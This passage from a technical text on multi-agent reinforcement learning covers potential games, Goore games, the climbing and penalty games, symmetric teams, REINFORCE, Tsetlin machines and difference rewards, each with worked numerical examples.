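The condition extends to every game with an exact potential function. This is a single function that changes by the same amount as a learner's reward whenever only that learner changes its action. In such a game, each learner's reward is the potential plus a term that depends only on the others' actions. Let F be the average value of the potential under the current probabilities. The slopes of F may differ from h, but the differences between them match those in h, so the learners move exactly as if they all received the potential as a shared reward.

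All congestion games have a potential, and so does the timber game when workers are paid their own site's wage. Its potential is the sum of the wages workers would get on arrival if they came to each site one at a time. When a worker moves, the sum loses the wage at the old site and gains the wage at the new one, so it changes by exactly as much as the mover's wage does.

The potential need not resemble the designer's objective. For the robots rewarded with their own credited value, it can be set to zero at the joint action where both go to the crate:

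| Joint action (A, B) | Potential under own rewards | Designer's objective |
|---|---|---|
| crate, crate | 0 | 0.9 |
| boxes, crate | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| crate, boxes | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| boxes, boxes | 0.35 | 0.6 |

These learners move steadily towards the boxes and cannot cycle. In the timber game, going from the best split to the equilibrium raises the potential by about 1,319 roubles but lowers total earnings by 3,307. A potential function guarantees that learning settles, but the designer still has to check what quantity the learning increases.

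In games without a potential, learners with different rewards may cycle through the same choices without settling. For example, if robot A gains by matching robot B and B gains by differing from A, four switches bring the pair back to where it began, and each switch benefits the robot that makes it. This game can't have a potential, because the potential would have to rise with every switch and still return to its starting value.

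*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) proves that every path converges to a single point in congestion games with linear costs and in networks of two-player coordination games. A rising potential alone shows only that the path approaches a set of resting points, and if these form a continuous line or surface, the path might drift along it without end. From almost all starting points, the path converges to a "weakly stable" equilibrium, meaning that if one randomizing player fixes on any of the actions it randomizes over, every other randomizing player remains indifferent among its own.

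### What the team climbs under shared reward

With a shared reward, every learner's h is a slope of the same function, the average shared reward at the current probabilities. This average is the potential. If the designer uses the objective as the shared reward, the group increases the average objective, even though no learner has information about the others. For the robots at even odds, the average reward is 0.625 and rising.

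The climb normally ends at a mode, and could end at a mixture only by an unlikely balance. This is because, with the other learners held fixed, the average reward is a straight-line function of any one learner's probabilities, so it has no curvature along any single learner's direction. Thathachar and Arvind (1997), in *Solution of Goore game using modules of stochastic learning automata*, use this to show that the mixed resting points of their game are unstable. The matrix that describes small movements around such a point is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so its growth rates add up to zero. Unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive, so the point is a saddle and the learners move away from it in that direction.

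If there is only one mode, it is the best joint action, and the team finds it. Thathachar and Arvind report that earlier work had proved that reward-inaction learners in this case can make the probability of missing the best joint action as low as one likes by using a small enough step size. Several modes are not a problem if they are equally good, as in the pooled timber game, where it doesn't matter which 51 workers are at site A.

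The team can end at any mode, even when some are worse than others. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that rules like theirs cannot guarantee the best mode. Each learner follows the slope of the average reward at the current probabilities, and that slope gives no information about a higher peak elsewhere.

### A Goore game with three learners

In the pooled timber game, only the number of workers at each site matters. Thathachar and Arvind define a Goore game as one in which every learner has the same two actions and all receive the same random reward, whose average depends only on how many chose the first action. They credit the game to Tsetlin and compare it to a muscle, where each motor unit contributes either a fixed force or none and the right number must contract to lift a weight.

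An invented game with three learners is enough to show how a team can miss the best mode. Each learner chooses A or B, and all three receive the same reward:

| Number choosing B | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 |

The joint action in which every learner chooses A is a mode with reward 1, since the reward would fall to 0.2 if one learner switched to B. Every learner choosing B is also a mode, with reward 0.8, which would fall to 0.5 if one switched to A. Joint actions that mix A and B are not modes.

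Suppose all three start at even odds. From one learner's point of view, the other two produce no B's a quarter of the time, one B half the time and two B's a quarter of the time. The average reward from each action is then:

- B: 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.500
- A: 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.475

B has a slightly higher expected reward for all three learners, so they all drift towards B. As they do, B's lead grows, because the reward of 1 requires both of the others to choose A, and that becomes rarer. On the smooth path, the team ends with a reward of 0.8 instead of 1.

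Choosing B instead of A lowers the shared reward by 0.8 if both other learners choose A, and raises it by 0.3 otherwise. So B is better when the chance that both others choose A is below 0.3/1.1, or about 27 per cent. If each of them is equally likely to choose A or B, that chance is 25 per cent, just low enough to favour B. When all three learners have the same probability of choosing B, the dividing line between the two modes is at 0.478. A team that starts at 0.47 goes to the better mode, and one that starts at 0.5 goes to the worse one.

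Starting at even odds leads the team to the inferior mode here, because B earns more on average at those odds and the learners correctly favor it.

Chance can carry the team across the line to the better mode, and it does so more often when the steps are larger. All three learners choose A in the first round one time in eight. With b = 0.1, that single round lowers each learner's probability of B from 0.5 to 0.45, which is already across the line. Treating the random steps as noise around the smooth path gives a rough estimate that a team starting at even odds finds the better mode just under a quarter of the time with b = 0.01, and about 1 per cent of the time with b = 0.001. A smaller step makes a single learner more likely to succeed, but it makes this team more likely to fail because chance is less likely to carry it across the line.

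Thathachar and Arvind prove that in any Goore game, including those with several modes, the stable resting points under reward-inaction correspond exactly to the pure Nash equilibria. In one of their simulations the average reward is 2(x − 0.3)², where x is the fraction of learners choosing the first action. This function has modes at x = 0, where the reward is 0.18, and at x = 1, where it is 0.98. They counted a run as wrong only if it ended at neither mode, so a team that ended at x = 0 counted as correct despite earning less than a fifth of the reward available at x = 1. This is a fair test of the theorem, but a designer would want to know how many runs ended at each mode.

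### How large the basins are

The basin of attraction of a mode is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. If the designer has no idea where the learners will start, the size of the basin gives the odds of ending at that mode.

Panageas and Piliouras compute these sizes exactly for some small games. Their standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. The stag is worth more, but in their version it is the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it more than two-thirds of the time. From a random starting point, the hunters end up with hares 73.64 per cent of the time and with the stag the rest of the time.

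The calculation uses the ratio of x(1 − x)⁴ to y(1 − y)⁴, which stays constant along every path. Here x and y are the probabilities that the robots with the shared reward go to the crate. The boundary between the two basins passes through the saddle at x = y = 0.2, where the ratio is 1, so the ratio is 1 along the whole boundary. The area beneath this curve shows that about 11 per cent of all starting points lead to the boxes and about 89 per cent to the crate.

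Robots starting at random would therefore move an average value of about 0.87, which is within 4 per cent of the best. Using the worse mode alone, the price of anarchy would be 1.5. Panageas and Piliouras propose an "average price of anarchy" that likewise weights each equilibrium by the size of its basin. In one family of coordination games, the ordinary price of anarchy grows without limit in proportion to a parameter w, while the average version stays between 1.15 and 1.21. When n learners each place one job on one of n identical machines, and the designer wants to minimise the load on the busiest machine, the ordinary price of anarchy keeps growing with n because it counts mixed equilibria. The average version is exactly 1 because learning almost never ends at the bad mixed equilibria.

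Such averages assume that all starting points are equally likely. But a designer who sets the starting probabilities starts the system in the same basin on every run. In the Goore game, for example, every team that starts at exactly even odds is on the same side of the line.

### What a fixed step size can do

Sastry and colleagues prove "weak convergence" to the smooth path as b goes to zero. Over any fixed stretch of the equation's time, the probability that the learners stray from the path by more than any given margin goes to zero with b. The theorem doesn't cover what happens over unlimited time at a fixed b. One unit of time takes 1/b rounds, so the guarantee improves only as learning slows down. In the three-learner Goore game, the smooth path takes about 17 units of time to go from even odds to a 95 per cent chance of B, or 1,700 rounds at b = 0.01.

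At a fixed b, the learners can settle on a joint action that is not an equilibrium. Any joint action with a positive reward becomes more probable when it occurs, even if a better one is available. Suppose the robots share the reward and start at even odds, and in the first round A carries boxes while B goes to the crate. They receive 0.5, so both actions become more probable. Each time the robots repeat them, the probabilities rise again. These increases shrink in such a way that the robots have a nonzero chance of never doing anything else.

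With b = 0.5, the robots have a 0.8 per cent chance of choosing boxes and crate in the first round and every round after it. The mirror-image joint action has the same chance, so the total for these two accidents is 1.7 per cent, not counting those that begin later. With b = 0.1, the total is below one in a billion.

Later papers treat this as a defect of the rule. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) lists convergence to joint actions that are not Nash equilibria among the main problems of several reinforcement rules, and adds a small random disturbance to each learner's choices to prevent it. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that such convergence remains possible with a constant step size, even when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that step sizes that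 shrink over time behave differently.

How small b must be depends on the game and the number of learners. Thathachar and Arvind looked for the largest b that gave no wrong result in twenty runs of a Goore game with a single best number. This b was 0.2 for four learners, 0.01 for eight and 0.005 for sixteen. The average number of rounds needed rose from 84 to 12,025 and then to 61,279.

### When the best joint action is risky

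In the three-learner game, the learners settle on the inferior mode because any learner that aims for the better one alone loses heavily. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) presented two games that make this loss severe, and researchers have used them as tests ever since.

Their learners use a simple form of Q-learning instead of the reward-inaction rule. Each learner keeps an estimate of every action's average reward and moves the estimate a little towards each new reward. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores others, less often over time.

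In the penalty game, two learners each choose one of three actions and receive the same reward. They get 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, and 2 if both choose their second. If one chooses its first and the other its third, they get a penalty k, which is zero or negative. All other combinations give a reward of 0.

Both joint actions worth 10 are modes, and so is the one worth 2. Early on, the learners choose more or less at random, so the first action averages (10 + k)/3 and the second averages 2/3. The first therefore does better only when k is above −8. With k = −100, it averages −30. Each learner's exploration makes the other's first and third actions look worse than the second, so both learners move to the second, and each move confirms the other learner's estimate. Claus and Boutilier found that the nearer k was to zero, the more often their learners reached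 a joint action worth 10.

Their climbing game has these shared rewards:

| | B: first | B: second | B: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A: second | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A: third | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In one game, two learners, A and B, share a reward and each choose among three actions. The best joint action earns 11, and a second local optimum earns 7. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates each action's average reward while the other learner still chooses at random. A's three actions average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, and B's average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both learners therefore move to their third action and earn a reward of 5.

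In the experiments of Claus and Boutilier, the learners leave this pair of actions in stages, because it is not an equilibrium. As long as A keeps to its third action, B earns 6 from its second and only 5 from its third, so B switches. A can then earn 7 from its second action instead of 6 from its third, so it switches too, and both learners stay there. A can take a long time to follow B, because A's second action is better than its third only once B chooses its second more than five-sixths of the time. The whole process took a large part of a run of about 2,500 rounds.

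No such series of improving steps leads from 7 to 11. If B divided its choices between its first and second actions, A's first action would be its best reply only when B chose its own first more than 77 per cent of the time. When one learner tries its first action while the other stays with its second, the reward falls by 37 points.

Claus and Boutilier prove that their learners reach a pure equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1, if step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and exploration continues but fades. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, and Claus and Boutilier warn that fading exploration can make the final moves too slow for the guarantee to be very useful in complicated games. The 2024 experiments on centralized critics tested two different learning methods, and both stopped at the joint action worth 5, which is not a mode. They probably stopped there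 because B had almost ceased to try its second action by the time that action would have increased the reward.

Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that observe each other's actions and estimate the value of each joint action separately. The extra information helped little by itself. In a simple two-action game with a reward of 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, these learners settled only a little sooner than learners that ignored each other. They average the joint-action values according to how often they expect the other learner to choose each action, so they arrive at nearly the same values for their own actions. The extra information becomes useful only if they explore differently, for example by trying actions that would earn a high reward if the other learner cooperated. Claus and Boutilier thought that little could be done for learners that lack this information, and researchers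 have since tested that view with newer learning rules.

Researchers still use both games. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) runs the penalty game with k from −100 to 0 and points out that the inferior equilibria are attractive because deviating from them lowers the reward only slightly. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game to test whether a method can escape a local optimum, and notes that many algorithms fail to stabilize at the reward of 11. Larger and more capable learners face the same rewards, so they settle on the same inferior outcomes as long as they judge each action by its average reward against a partner that is still exploring.

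### Teams of identical copies

Designers often train one strategy and install a copy in each member of the team, rather than training every learner separately. This changes the search, because all the members must now change together and in the same way.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) covers teams whose interchangeable members share one reward and follow a common strategy. It shows that if no small change to the common strategy improves the team's reward, no member can improve it by changing its own strategy alone, however large the change. The result also holds for teams with several kinds of interchangeable member, where each kind has its own common strategy.

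The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one member could improve the reward by switching to some action. If every member shifts a tiny amount of probability to that action, the shift almost always changes the behaviour of at most one member, because the chance of changing two at once is far smaller. When it changes exactly one, the team gains on average, by assumption. The small common change would therefore improve the reward, so the strategy was not a local optimum.

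Two self-driving taxis illustrate what the theorem leaves out. One group of passengers needs to go home and another to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both serve the same one. The best strategy for both taxis to share is for each to toss its own coin, which earns the team 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because either destination earns an average of 1.5 when the other taxi is tossing a coin. But if one taxi leans slightly towards home, the other does better by going to work, and together they can reach 2.

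Emmons and colleagues prove this in general. Except in games with certain ties, a local optimum among common strategies withstands small joint changes that differ between members if and only if it is deterministic. The coin toss is one of the saddles that separate learners leave. Two reward-inaction learners with even starting odds would start there, but their first random draws would push them off it, and they would end up serving different groups. Separate learning does better than copying here because it lets the members become different.

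When all learners must use the same strategy, the best one can be stable and still fall short of the best joint action. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If the robots all randomized between b and c with the same probabilities, they would reach the second outcome at most 39 per cent of the time, so the best common strategy is for all to choose a. This strategy is deterministic and withstands small changes of every kind.

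Emmons and colleagues generated symmetric games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination, to find out how common the unstable optima are. They searched each game for the best common strategy with ten runs of a standard optimization method and ten of the replicator equation. When the rewards were random, the best strategy found was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the size of the game. When the highest rewards always went to players who chose the same action, the best strategy found was never mixed.

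In the experiments, a single run reached the best strategy found up to 93 per cent of the time in small random games, but as little as 24 per cent of the time in larger random games and in coordination games. The two methods had similar success rates. Taking the best of ten runs, each from a new random starting point, raised the success rate to at least 87 per cent.

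## Does it still work with very many learners?

The convergence theorems for shared reward hold for any number of learners, provided the step size is small enough. How small depends heavily on the number of learners, because each added learner makes the shared reward a less reliable guide for the others.

### One choice among a hundred

Suppose 101 learners each choose between two actions. One action adds 1 to the total and the other adds nothing, and every learner receives the total as its reward. A learner that switches to the useful action raises its reward by 1. If the other 100 still choose each action with equal probability, they contribute 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The learner therefore has to detect an effect one-fifth the size of the standard deviation in its reward.

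Granmo gives a general formula for W + 1 learners. Let p be the probability that a learner takes its first action, and let μ be the average change in the objective when one learner switches.

1. The strength of the signal is μ².
2. Each of the other W learners adds a variance of p(1 − p)μ² to the reward.
3. They choose independently, so their variances add up to W·p(1 − p)μ².
4. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore μ² / (W·p(1 − p)μ²) = 1/(W·p(1 − p)).

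With W = 100 and p = 0.5, the ratio is 1/(100 × 0.25) = 0.04. Larger rewards don't help, because μ cancels. If a learner tries both actions equally often, the number of rounds needed for the actions' average rewards to differ by two standard errors is about 16 divided by the ratio. That is 400 rounds here and 4,000 with a thousand other learners, provided the others keep their probabilities fixed in the meantime.

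The formula describes the best case, in which the reward itself is not random. The noise also fades as the learners settle on their actions. If the other 100 learners each take one action 99 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 1. But a team with several modes usually commits to one early, while the noise is still strong.

Large teams do even worse if the reward is a random win or loss. With W learners, each one's effect on the chance of winning is proportional to 1/W, while the randomness of the draw stays about the same, so the number of rounds needed grows with W². This is why a swindler in a group of ten needed a hundred times as many rounds under the common fund. The same kind of noise affects teams of language models that train on one shared reward.

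Tsetlin automata don't choose their actions at random, but random rewards and penalties move them between states, so they are still a source of noise for one another. Even in small groups, automata with a common fund needed a minimum amount of memory. Granmo cites Kleinrock and Tung (1996), who found that the number of states automata need in the Goore game grows without limit as the team grows.

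Automata in larger teams need more memory, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a team of W automata wins 80 per cent of the time when all of them choose correctly, and each wrong choice lowers this by 50/W percentage points. While the others choose correctly, an automaton needs a memory of about N = 11 in a team of ten, and about N = 97 in a team of a hundred, to stay with the right action 20 times as long as with the wrong one. It then stays with the right action for an average of 7 million rounds in the smaller team and more than 10^58 in the larger one, so the larger team could not adapt if its environment changed.

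### Sixteen learners and thirty-two copies

As the team grows, reward-inaction learners need smaller steps instead of more memory. In Thathachar and Arvind's simulations, the smaller steps made a team of sixteen take over 700 times as many rounds as a team of four.

Team size explains only part of this increase. The average reward followed a narrow bell curve that peaked when 30 per cent of the learners chose the first action. With more learners, the team can get closer to the peak, but a team that is off by one also loses less:

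| Learners | Best number choosing the first action | Average reward there | Best reward if off by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

Much of the jump from 84 rounds with four learners to 12,025 with eight probably comes from the rewards for wrong numbers. With four learners, every wrong number earns almost nothing, and reward-inaction learners hardly change without a reward. With eight, a team that is off by one still earns 0.51, which reinforces its mistake. The gap between the reward for the right number and the reward for being off by one stays at about 0.19 from eight to sixteen learners, so the fivefold increase in rounds over that range is a better guide to the effect of team size. The paper's standard of no wrong result in twenty runs is a loose test of accuracy, since a setting that fails 14 per cent of the time would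 still pass about once in twenty tries.

The paper's two-peaked test, in which reaching either peak counted as a success, took only 808 rounds with sixteen learners. All the learners started at even odds, and the smooth path from there leads to the better peak. Most runs therefore probably ended at that peak, but the paper gives only the combined result for both.

To speed up learning, Thathachar and Arvind replaced each learner with a module of n identical automata that share one set of probabilities. The first automaton in every module plays in one copy of the game, the second in another copy, and so on. After each round, a module adds up the rewards of all its members. Call this total q, and let q₁ be the part earned by members that took the first action. If x is the module's probability of taking the first action, then

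x(k+1) = x(k) + (b/n)·(q₁ − x(k)·q).

The probability of choosing the first action rises if that action's share of the reward was larger than its share of the choices. With b/n held fixed, the average change per round grows in proportion to n, while the random part grows only with the square root of n. The team therefore follows the same path n times as fast and about as accurately.

The simulation results are consistent with this. With 32 automata per module, the sixteen-learner game took 1,713 rounds instead of 61,279. But each round consisted of 32 plays, for a total of 54,816, so the team needed almost as much experience as before. Modules save time when a designer can run many copies of the environment at once, as in a simulation, but they don't make the shared reward more informative.

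### Neural networks as teams

A neural network can also be treated as a team of simple units arranged in layers, where each unit computes an output from the outputs of the layer before. The network learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. A teacher can tell the output units what they should have produced, but nobody knows in advance what the hidden units in the earlier layers should do.

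In *Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems*, Barto and Anderson (1985) proposed sending every unit the same evaluation of the whole network's behaviour and letting each unit learn from it by trial and error. They credit Harry Klopf with treating the units as "self-interested agents" and the network as a team. The approach had precedents, including a machine that Marvin Minsky built in 1951 from components that learned by random trial and reinforcement.

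Barto and Anderson describe the difficulty a single hidden unit faces. Its reward looks random, even if the environment always gives the same evaluation for the same network output, because the unit's action alone doesn't determine that output. Its odds of reward for a given action also change as the other units learn. Barto and Anderson expected the network to improve if every unit could improve its own performance under these conditions, but warned that following the slope of the evaluation can lead to a merely local optimum.

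Under Ronald Williams's REINFORCE rule, a standard method in reinforcement learning, each unit draws its output at random, with probabilities that depend on its inputs and weights. Every unit receives the same reward R.

1. The probability of a whole pattern of outputs is the product of the units' probabilities for their own outputs, given their inputs.
2. The average reward is the sum, over all patterns, of the pattern's probability times its average reward.
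3. Changing one unit's weights changes only that unit's factor in each product. The slope of the product is the product itself times the slope of the logarithm of that factor.
4. The slope of the average reward with respect to the unit's weights is therefore the average of R times the slope of the logarithm of the unit's own probability.

A unit can calculate R times this slope in every round from its own inputs, output and weights. If it changes its weights in proportion to the result, its average change follows the slope of the network's average reward, and it needs no information about the rest of the network.

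In the simplest case, a unit has one adjustable number w and outputs a = 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and a = 0 otherwise. REINFORCE changes w by b·R·(a − p). This is the reward-inaction formula applied to the log-odds of the action instead of its probability.

The warehouse robots with the shared reward show how noisy these steps are. At even odds, the four joint actions are equally likely. Counting the crate as a = 1, robot A's values of R·(a − p) are:

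| Joint action (A, B) | Shared reward | Step for A | Step after subtracting the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| crate, crate | 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.1375 |
| crate, boxes | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.0625 |
| boxes, crate | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.0625 |
| boxes, boxes | 0.6 | −0.30 | +0.0125 |
| **Average** | **0.625** | **+0.0375** | **+0.0375** |

The average step is exactly the slope of the average reward, but individual steps are up to twelve times as large and half of them go the wrong way. Subtracting a fixed baseline, such as the average reward of 0.625, makes the steps much smaller without changing their average. But it can't remove the variation caused by the other learners' choices, which grows with the number of learners.

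*Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, 2020) describes REINFORCE with a single broadcast reward as impractical for deep networks because of this noise. Backpropagation, the standard method, avoids the noise by working backwards from the output error to calculate the effect of every weight.

Chung's alternative, Weight Maximization, rewards each hidden unit for the change in the overall size of its outgoing weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Later units should strengthen their connections to a unit whose output helps them earn reward, so the size of a unit's outgoing weights indicates how useful it is to them.

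Although each hidden unit now pursues something other than the designer's objective, Chung proves that, on average, the network approximately follows the slope of the original reward. In the experiments, the network learned much faster with this method than with REINFORCE, and slightly more slowly than with backpropagation. The method also works for units with discrete outputs, which ordinary backpropagation can't handle directly.

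### The Tsetlin machine

Granmo's Tsetlin machine is a classifier built entirely from Tsetlin automata, sometimes tens of millions of them. Its inputs are bits, and each bit and its negation are called literals. A clause is a list of literals, such as "x₁ and not x₂", and is true when all of its literals are true. Each clause has its own team of automata, one per literal, and each automaton decides whether to include its literal in the clause. When they are true, half of the clauses vote for a class and the other half vote against it, and the majority decides.

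On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, Granmo used 40,000 clauses. Each image has 784 pixels and therefore 1,568 literals, so the machine contained about 63 million automata. It classified 98.2 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 98.6 per cent for a simple neural network with 800 hidden units. Each automaton had only 256 states, despite the size of the team.

Such small memories are enough because the automata don't share a reward. When an example belongs to the class that a clause votes for, the automata in that clause receive what Granmo calls Type I feedback, which here will be called pattern feedback. It depends on a number s that the designer chooses:

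- If the clause and the literal are both true, an automaton that includes the literal gets a reward with probability (s − 1)/s, and one that leaves it out gets a penalty with the same probability.
- Otherwise, an automaton that includes the literal gets a penalty with probability 1/s, and one that leaves it out gets a reward with the same probability.

Let θ be the fraction of the class's examples for which the clause would be true with the literal included. If a penalty counts as −1, including the literal gives an average reward of θ(s − 1)/s − (1 − θ)/s = θ − 1/s, and leaving it out gives 1/s − θ. Pattern feedback therefore favours adding literals as long as the clause still covers more than 1/s of the class's examples.

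When an example does not belong to the class, the clause should be false. If it is true, every automaton that left out a false literal gets a penalty, because including any one of those literals would have made the clause false. Granmo calls this Type II feedback, but we will call it corrective feedback.

The votes determine how often a clause receives feedback. Let v be the votes for the class minus the votes against it, and let T be a target that the designer sets. When an example belongs to the class, the probability of feedback is (T − v)/2T, with v limited to the range from −T to T. With T = 10, it is 0.3 when v = 4 and zero when v reaches 10. Once enough clauses recognize an example, the machine stops reinforcing them for it, so other clauses can learn different patterns.

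Each automaton's reward thus depends mainly on its own literal and the output of its own clause. The rest of the machine affects only how often feedback arrives, so adding clauses doesn't bury each automaton's signal in noise.

### Do the equilibria match the best classifier?

Because the feedback doesn't contain the machine's accuracy, Granmo has to show that the automata will nevertheless maximize it. The paper claims that the Nash equilibria of the game correspond to the formulas that classify most accurately, so learning has "no local optima", only global ones. The proof makes several assumptions about the data:

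- Each class consists of a known number of sub-patterns, and a single clause can describe each of them.
- Each sub-pattern covers more than 1/s of its class.
- Adding any further literal to its clause would reduce that coverage to less than 1/s.
- The inputs outside the sub-patterns make up less than 1/s of the class.
- The label is correct more than half the time within each sub-pattern.

The exclusive-or function (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1, can satisfy these conditions. Its two sub-patterns, "x₁ and not x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁", each cover half of the class. Adding an irrelevant random bit to either one would cut its coverage to a quarter, so s must be between 2 and 4. Granmo chose s = 3.9 after testing a range of values on XOR data with ten irrelevant bits and 40 per cent of the labels inverted. The machine reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on clean test data, compared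 with 95.4 per cent for a neural network.

Data with sub-patterns of unequal size can violate the conditions. If one sub-pattern covers 60 per cent of a class and another covers 10 per cent, s must be above 10 for the machine to learn the smaller one. At that setting, a clause for the larger one gains by adding irrelevant literals, since it still covers 30 per cent with one of them and 15 per cent with two. The machine then needs several clauses to cover what one clause could describe. Granmo had a similar problem with a board-game dataset that needed s = 40 and 10,000 clauses, and suggested giving different clauses different values of s.

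In small cases, one can check the equilibria by listing every joint action. *Energy-frugal and Interpretable AI Hardware Design using Learning Automata* (2023) does this for four automata that build one clause. Under the feedback rules for XOR with 1/s = 0.375, the first automaton earns −0.625 on average if all four leave out their literals, and could earn 0.125 by including its own. Only two of the sixteen joint actions are equilibria, and all the others introduce prediction errors.

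Irrelevant bits make s harder to choose. Suppose a clause for XOR contains only the irrelevant bit x₃. Pattern feedback alone would keep x₁ out, because adding it would lower the clause's coverage from a half to a quarter. Corrective feedback favors adding x₁, because the clause is also true for half of the examples outside the class, and x₁ is false in half of those. If the two kinds of feedback arrive equally often, the reward is (1/s − 0.25) − 0.25 for leaving out x₁ and 0.25 − 1/s for including it, so including it is better only if s is above 8/3. With s between 2 and 8/3, the useless clause is an equilibrium of its own team's game, even though the data meet the listed conditions. The machine then depends on its votes to make corrective feedback more frequent.

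Even if every equilibrium is a good classifier, the automata still have to reach one. In the first version of the paper, Granmo gave only a sketch of a convergence proof. Later papers have proved convergence for specific functions:

- *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the IDENTITY- and NOT Operators* (2020) shows that a machine with one clause can learn to copy or invert a single bit.
- Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator*, prove that two clauses can learn XOR, and that the target T leads them to different sub-patterns.
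- Jiao, Zhang and Granmo (2021), in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the AND and the OR*, prove the same kind of result for those two functions. For OR, one clause can represent two sub-patterns at once.

The proofs for XOR, AND and OR show that learning converges with probability 1 over unlimited time, but not how long it takes. As of 2026, *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines for Basic Boolean Operators*, by Zhang, Jiao and Granmo, lists earlier results for one bit with and without noise and for XOR without noise, and adds AND and OR without noise. A version of that work is titled *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines Under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions*. Basic logical functions are far simpler than recognizing handwritten digits, so the evidence that 63 million automata can cooperate on such a task is experimental.

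Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* that the standard machine has no explicit loss (a measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce). Their version calculates the loss for each example, inverts the output of one clause and calculates the loss again. If a clause was true and inverting it would increase the loss, the clause receives pattern feedback. If inverting it would reduce the loss, it receives corrective feedback. A larger change in loss makes feedback more likely. This is close to giving each clause a difference reward, and it takes little computation because inverting a clause changes each vote total only by that clause's weight.

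With a suitable loss, the new version matched or improved on the standard machine on five of six datasets, measured by accuracy and by F1 score, which combines missed and false detections. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 85.5 to 88.6 per cent, while accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.75 to 98.55 per cent.

The choice of loss mattered most on a collection of online comments with 28 emotion labels, many of them rare. A loss designed for rare labels raised the average F1 score across labels from 28 to 37 per cent but made the machine's confidence estimates less accurate. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, made the errors in those estimates eleven times smaller but lowered the F1 score to 26 per cent. With the standard feedback rule, the designer cannot choose between these objectives.

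## How can local rewards be designed to serve the whole?

Rewarding learners for their own results can work against the designer's objective, and a shared reward becomes too noisy in a large group. In *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) assume that each learner is good at raising whatever reward it receives, and ask which rewards would then lead to a high value of the designer's objective. The designer of a group of programs can choose the whole reward, whereas a government can only add incentives to goals that people already have.

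### Two requirements

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, state the first requirement for each learner separately. Let G(z) be the designer's objective at joint action z, and let g_i(z) be learner i's reward. For any two joint actions z and z′ that differ only in what learner i does,

g_i(z) ≥ g_i(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′).

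A learner's reward then rises exactly when its own change raises the objective. Wolpert and colleagues call such a system "factored", and later papers also describe the rewards as "aligned" with the objective.

If the rewards add up to the objective, any change that benefits every learner raises the total, but a learner can still lose by making a change that would do so. In the district game, the swindlers' takings add up to the total, but the swindler whose move would raise it loses by moving.

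Second, a learner's reward should depend mainly on its own action. Wolpert and colleagues divide the reward's sensitivity to the learner's own action by its sensitivity to the other learners' actions, and call the ratio "learnability". A shared reward is always aligned, but its learnability falls as the group grows.

Tumer and Agogino (2002) note in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* that a reward generally can't be both aligned and independent of what the others do. When one of the warehouse robots moves from the boxes to the crate, it raises the total by 0.4 if the other robot is at the crate but lowers it by 0.1 if the other robot is on the boxes. An aligned reward for going to the crate must therefore depend on what the other robot is doing.

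### The difference reward

The difference reward compares the objective with what it would have been without the learner:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i).

Suppose learner i switches from one action to another while the others carry on as before.

1. G(z without i) stays the same, because i's action does not appear in it.
2. D_i therefore changes by exactly as much as G(z).
3. The two always rise and fall together, so the reward is aligned.

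With difference rewards, the objective is a potential function for the learners' game, so reward-inaction learners follow the same smooth path as under a shared reward, though their speed changes if the designer has to rescale the reward to fit between 0 and 1. Difference rewards can, however, reduce the noise. For the 101 learners that each add 1 or 0 to a total, each learner's difference reward is its own 1 or 0, with no noise from the others.

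In the district game, two swindlers who share the rich district each have a difference reward of 0, because the district would still yield 100 roubles if either one left. Either could add 40 by moving to an empty poor district. Once one has moved, the swindler left in the rich district adds 100 and the other nine add 40 each. Anyone who then joined the rich district would add 0 there, so the best total, 460 roubles, is stable. The reward signal is as clear as when each swindler keeps his own takings, and ten times as strong as under the common fund.

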